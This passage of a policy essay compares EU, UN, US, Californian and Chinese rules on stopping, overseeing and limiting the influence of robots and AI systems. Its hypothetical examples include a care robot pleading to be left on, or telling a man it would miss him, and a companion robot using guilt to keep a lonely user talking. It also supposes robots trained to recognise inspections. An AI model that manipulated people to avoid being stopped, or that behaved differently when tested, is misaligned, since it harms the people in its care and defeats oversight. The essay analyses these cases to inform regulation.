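Most machines also need an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly. It must end the dangerous process as fast as possible "without creating additional risks", and trigger protective movements where necessary. A humanoid that kneels fits this wording better than one that collapses. The annex exempts machines on which an emergency stop wouldn't lessen the risk. The danger of a fall is a weak argument for leaving the button off a humanoid, because a button that makes the robot kneel does lessen the risk.

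The Regulation adds duties for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that work with varying degrees of autonomy:

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must record data on the safety-related decisions of its software, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.

If a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, an independent body must assess that system before the machine goes on sale. It is unclear how far this requirement applies to a robot whose neural network stopped learning before the robot left the factory. A manufacturer could argue that such a network no longer evolves, but its behaviour may be just as hard to predict.

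Mobile machines that work autonomously must, where relevant, have a supervisory function. HMS Networks, which sells industrial networking equipment, highlights this as a new requirement for manufacturers of these machines. The function lets a remote supervisor receive information from the machine, including alerts about danger, and stop it, restart it or send it to a safe position. The supervisor may take these actions only while able to see the area where the machine moves, directly or through cameras. The machine must not run when the supervisory function is off.

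This would give the man in the chair an outsider who could stop the robot, but it would also put cameras in his home. The Regulation also sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise. If many robots raised an alert at once, a person supervising 200 of them would have the same problem as Waymo's remote workers.

The Regulation has few rules that bear on influence. Manufacturers must reduce the psychological stress of working with a machine. An autonomous machine must respond to people appropriately, through words, gestures or facial expressions, and communicate what it is about to do and why. Information needed to control a machine must be unambiguous and must not overload the operator, and sales literature must not contradict the safety instructions. An inspector could reasonably object if the care robot called a grip normal while its sensors measured an unsafe force. But the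 Regulation does not prohibit the robot from repeating a true statement until the man gives up.

National authorities enforce the Regulation. They can have a dangerous machine withdrawn from sale or recalled from its users, and each country sets its own penalties.

The Regulation doesn't cover motor vehicles, weapons, machines built for military or police use, or research machines in temporary laboratory use. It also excludes household appliances that fall under European rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, which don't require an emergency stop. A robot vacuum cleaner is clearly an appliance, but it's debatable whether a humanoid that cleans and cooks is one, and a manufacturer could save money by classifying it as one. Noncompliant robots can be shown at trade fairs if a visible sign identifies them as noncompliant and the exhibitor protects the public.

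### The AI Act on oversight and manipulation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains both demands. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
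- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

The second item makes Article 14 unusual among control rules because it covers a person who has a working button but trusts the machine too much to press it. However, awareness is a weak remedy, because a man who knows that people over-trust robots may still believe that this robot is right about his arm.

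Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits two kinds of influence. The first is using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. This ban applies only if the technique leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The second is exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. Both bans apply even if the provider didn't intend to distort anyone's behaviour. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

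A regulator would have a good case if the care robot's remark about missing the man led him to leave it on until it broke his wrist. The case would be much weaker if a companion robot used guilt to keep a lonely woman talking for an extra hour, because one lost hour is hardly significant harm. A hundred such evenings might be significant harm, particularly if she stopped seeing her friends, since the Act's recitals also count psychological harm.

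These provisions take effect at different times. The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The Act also requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Enforcement of these transparency rules began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Article 14 does not apply yet.

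A companion robot could fall under Article 14 if it recognises emotions from faces or voices, because the Act classes systems that do this as high-risk. The rules for high-risk systems of this kind start on 2 December 2027. The Act already bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety purposes, so a factory robot may not read a worker's mood to work out how best to persuade her.

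### How the Digital Omnibus moved machinery

On 27 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, no longer apply directly. Before this change, a robot with high-risk AI would have had to comply with both those requirements and the Machinery Regulation.

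Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that Parliament and the member states can block but not rewrite. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

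Supporters of the change argue that two overlapping laws take up manufacturers' time without making anyone safer. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Machinery specialists would also write and enforce the rules for machines, which makes sense for questions such as how a humanoid should stop. The European Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* (2026) press release.

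Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, argue against it on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and doesn't brake. The driver stops it just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the software failed. They also argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that workers have no guarantee the Commission will transfer every safeguard in full.

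They are right that the Act had such mechanisms, and the Omnibus itself lists several of them. Their forklift example is less convincing, because the Machinery Regulation will require records of safety decisions from January 2027, at least for machines with self-evolving behaviour. Their description of a two-year limbo also needs qualifying. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for AI in all regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028, so Article 14 wouldn't have protected the forklift's driver before then even if machinery had stayed where it was.

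The greater danger is that the replacement will be late or weak. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply. But Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of those standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) implementation timeline. Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard can explain how to meet a legal duty but can't create one.

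The Commission's list omits the safeguard in Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Machinery law mainly regulates manufacturers, so it leaves a gap. Workplace safety law may fill part of that gap for forklift drivers, but it does much less for a man at home whose care company has assigned nobody to oversee the robot.

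The move may also have weakened the ban on manipulation. For high-risk AI in machinery, the amended Act applies only the article that classifies the system, a provision on real-world testing and the Act's closing articles. Read literally, the Act no longer applies Article 5, which contains the ban, to such a system, and the Commission doesn't have to copy it into machinery law. Chat software separate from the robot's safety functions would still fall under the ban, but a single model that controls the robot's grip and talks to the man might not. A court might well reject this reading, because lawmakers wrote the ban for AI systems in general. The Commission could resolve the question by adding a sentence to the new rules.

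### Cars that a driver can override

For cars, UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which let the driver look away on certain roads. The regulation took effect in 2021 and binds manufacturers in countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan but not the United States.

The driver must be able to override the system by steering or by braking harder than the car is braking. The steering override must require enough force to prevent accidental activation. But the car may reduce or ignore the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This exception is a narrow version of Airbus's hard limit, and it also depends on accurate sensors.

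If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car automatically starts to slow down, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. The slowest drivers may have only just started to take over by then, so the automatic stop is essential. Approval authorities test these functions before the model goes on sale, so the rules requiring them are some of the best-enforced override rules for any robot.

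A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to override it. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous vehicles therefore requires a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely.

Vehicle rules barely address influence over people, except in advertising. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates offences for marketing that could mislead people into thinking a car can safely drive itself. These offences protect the driver's ability to override the car, because a driver who believes such marketing may stop watching the road.

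### Weapons that an operator can deactivate

The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon's interface must be readily understandable, show the system's status, and give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. The department must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the engagement or seek further input from its operator.

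The directive is internal policy, not a law passed by Congress, so the department can change it. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, though the deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military needs.

The directive reserves the override for trained operators, whereas anyone near a care robot should be able to stop it. The difference is sensible because an enemy would use a public stop button on a weapon. But it leaves civilians near the weapon entirely dependent on an operator who may be far away. The directive has no separate limit on how a weapon's software may influence its operator. A display that marks a target as "95% certain" could meet the requirement for a clear interface and still make the operator less likely to intervene.

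### A chatbot law that probably reaches some robots

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. It defines them as AI systems that give humanlike responses in natural language and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The definition doesn't require a screen or exclude systems with a physical body, such as robots. It exempts voice-controlled speakers only if they don't sustain a relationship or give responses likely to stir the user's emotions.

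A robot that holds such conversations therefore probably counts, although the legislature had software in mind and courts would have to confirm that reading. A warehouse robot or one that only handles customer service wouldn't count. The care robot is a borderline case because its main job is lifting, but it has talked to the man every day for a year and told him it would miss him.

If the law applies, the company must disclose that the robot is artificial wherever a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If the company knows a user is a minor, the robot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the robot isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

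None of this would stop the care robot from pleading with an adult. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep users engaged, but legislators removed that part. The law also gives no one a right to a stop button, because people can close an app without one.

### What an inspector could measure

The control rules are mostly easy to test. An inspector can time a stop, jam the radio link, release the button to see whether the robot restarts, and turn off the supervisor's display to see whether the robot halts. Over-reliance, which Article 14 addresses, is harder to test, but the inspector could insert 20 false "grip normal" messages into a supervisor's shift and count how many the supervisor catches. The Act sets no pass mark, so somebody would have to decide whether catching 15 out of 20 is good enough.

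Limits on influence are easiest to test when they cover specific behaviour. Suppose a rule forbade robots from making emotional appeals after a user says goodbye, reaches for the stop button or turns off emotional mode. An inspector could stage 1,000 such moments with varied wording and count the appeals. If there were none, the true rate under those conditions would probably be below 0.3%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of trials. Companies might train their robots to recognise inspections, so some tests should use logs from real homes, with the users' consent.

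Measuring the effect on people takes a much larger study. If 98% of users would stop a silent faulty robot and 91% would stop one that talks, an inspector would need about 160 homes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A laboratory test with a dozen volunteers would probably not detect it. Article 5 presents a similar difficulty, because a regulator has to establish what people would have decided without the manipulation. This is nearly impossible to prove for one person, but feasible for a large group if the company has to hand over the results of its own experiments.

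China's rule on optimisation goals requires a different kind of inspection. An inspector would have to read the reward function, the criteria for choosing training data and the sales team's targets. Even then, a company could comply with the rule's wording and still increase use. Suppose it tests two voices and keeps the one with the higher user rating. That voice scores 4.6 stars and holds people's attention for 50 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 stars and 30 minutes for the other. The company gets two thirds more use from the voice it kept, although use was not a goal. Inspectors should therefore check how use changes after each update as well as what the company was optimising for.

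### When companionship becomes excessive

The proposed Chinese standard's limit on "excessive" companionship is the hardest of these rules to apply. The word had appeared in the debate without a numerical limit. Experts and regulators called for clear ethical boundaries on companion robots in July, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026), and the ministry is now responsible for setting one.

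A time limit would be simple, but time is a poor measure of harm. California's three-hour reminder for minors is one model, and in December 2025 China's internet regulator proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use in a draft rule on humanlike chat services. A two-hour cap would restrict a housebound widower who talks to a robot for three hours a day and may have nobody else to talk to, but not a teenager who spends one hour with it and may be using it to avoid her friends.

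Loss of human contact is a better measure. If the widower's calls and visits fall from ten a week to six after the robot arrives, the robot may have replaced them, or his daughter may have moved away. To distinguish the robot's effect from other causes, a manufacturer could compare homes that have the robot with similar homes on a waiting list. It couldn't do that for each user, and a regulator would have to wait months for the answer.

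Distress at losing the robot is an ambiguous measure of dependence, because people are also upset when they lose a good wheelchair. The care home resident who refused to sleep without Paro may have been dependent on it, or may just have slept better with it.

A workable standard could treat companionship as excessive whenever the robot acts to prolong it after the user has tried to end it. An inspector can test for this before the robot goes on sale. After that, manufacturers could monitor users' contact with other people across many homes and change the design if contact falls. The standard would still permit a robot that never pleads with users to stay but is so pleasant that they stop calling their friends. Whether the state should protect adults from that is a political question that measurement can't settle.

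### The rules compared

The dates and legal status are as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Legal force | Scope | Control duty | Influence duty | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's robot guidelines | Guidance, 30 November 2026 | Robots in development | Let people pause, adjust, terminate and take control | Don't optimise for longer use or attachment | Ethics review |
| China's humanoid ethics standard | Proposed, comments until 9 December 2026 | Humanoids | One-touch switch for emotional mode | Don't induce dependence; limit "excessive" companionship | Ban on sale, if adopted |
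| China's humanoid framework | Plan for standards, February 2026 | Humanoids and similar robots | Emergency stop and safe default state | Ethics included, details left to later standards | Depends on each standard |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding from 20 January 2027 | Most machines, but not cars, weapons or some home appliances | Stop controls and remote supervision | Reduce psychological stress; communicate clearly | Withdrawal, recall, national penalties |
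| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028; for machinery, only through delegated acts | High-risk AI | Let people override and stop the system | Keep overseers aware of over-reliance | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; machinery penalties are national |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Binding since February 2025 | AI systems, with some doubt about machinery | None | No manipulation that causes significant harm | Fines up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
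| UN Regulation No. 157 | Binding in countries that apply it, since 2021 | Automated lane keeping | Let the driver override by steering or braking | None | Approval before sale |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Department policy, revised 2023 | US military weapons | Let trained operators deactivate the system | Clear interface only | Internal review |
| California Senate Bill 243 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | Companion chatbots, probably including some robots | None | Disclose that it is AI; remind minors to take breaks | Private lawsuits |
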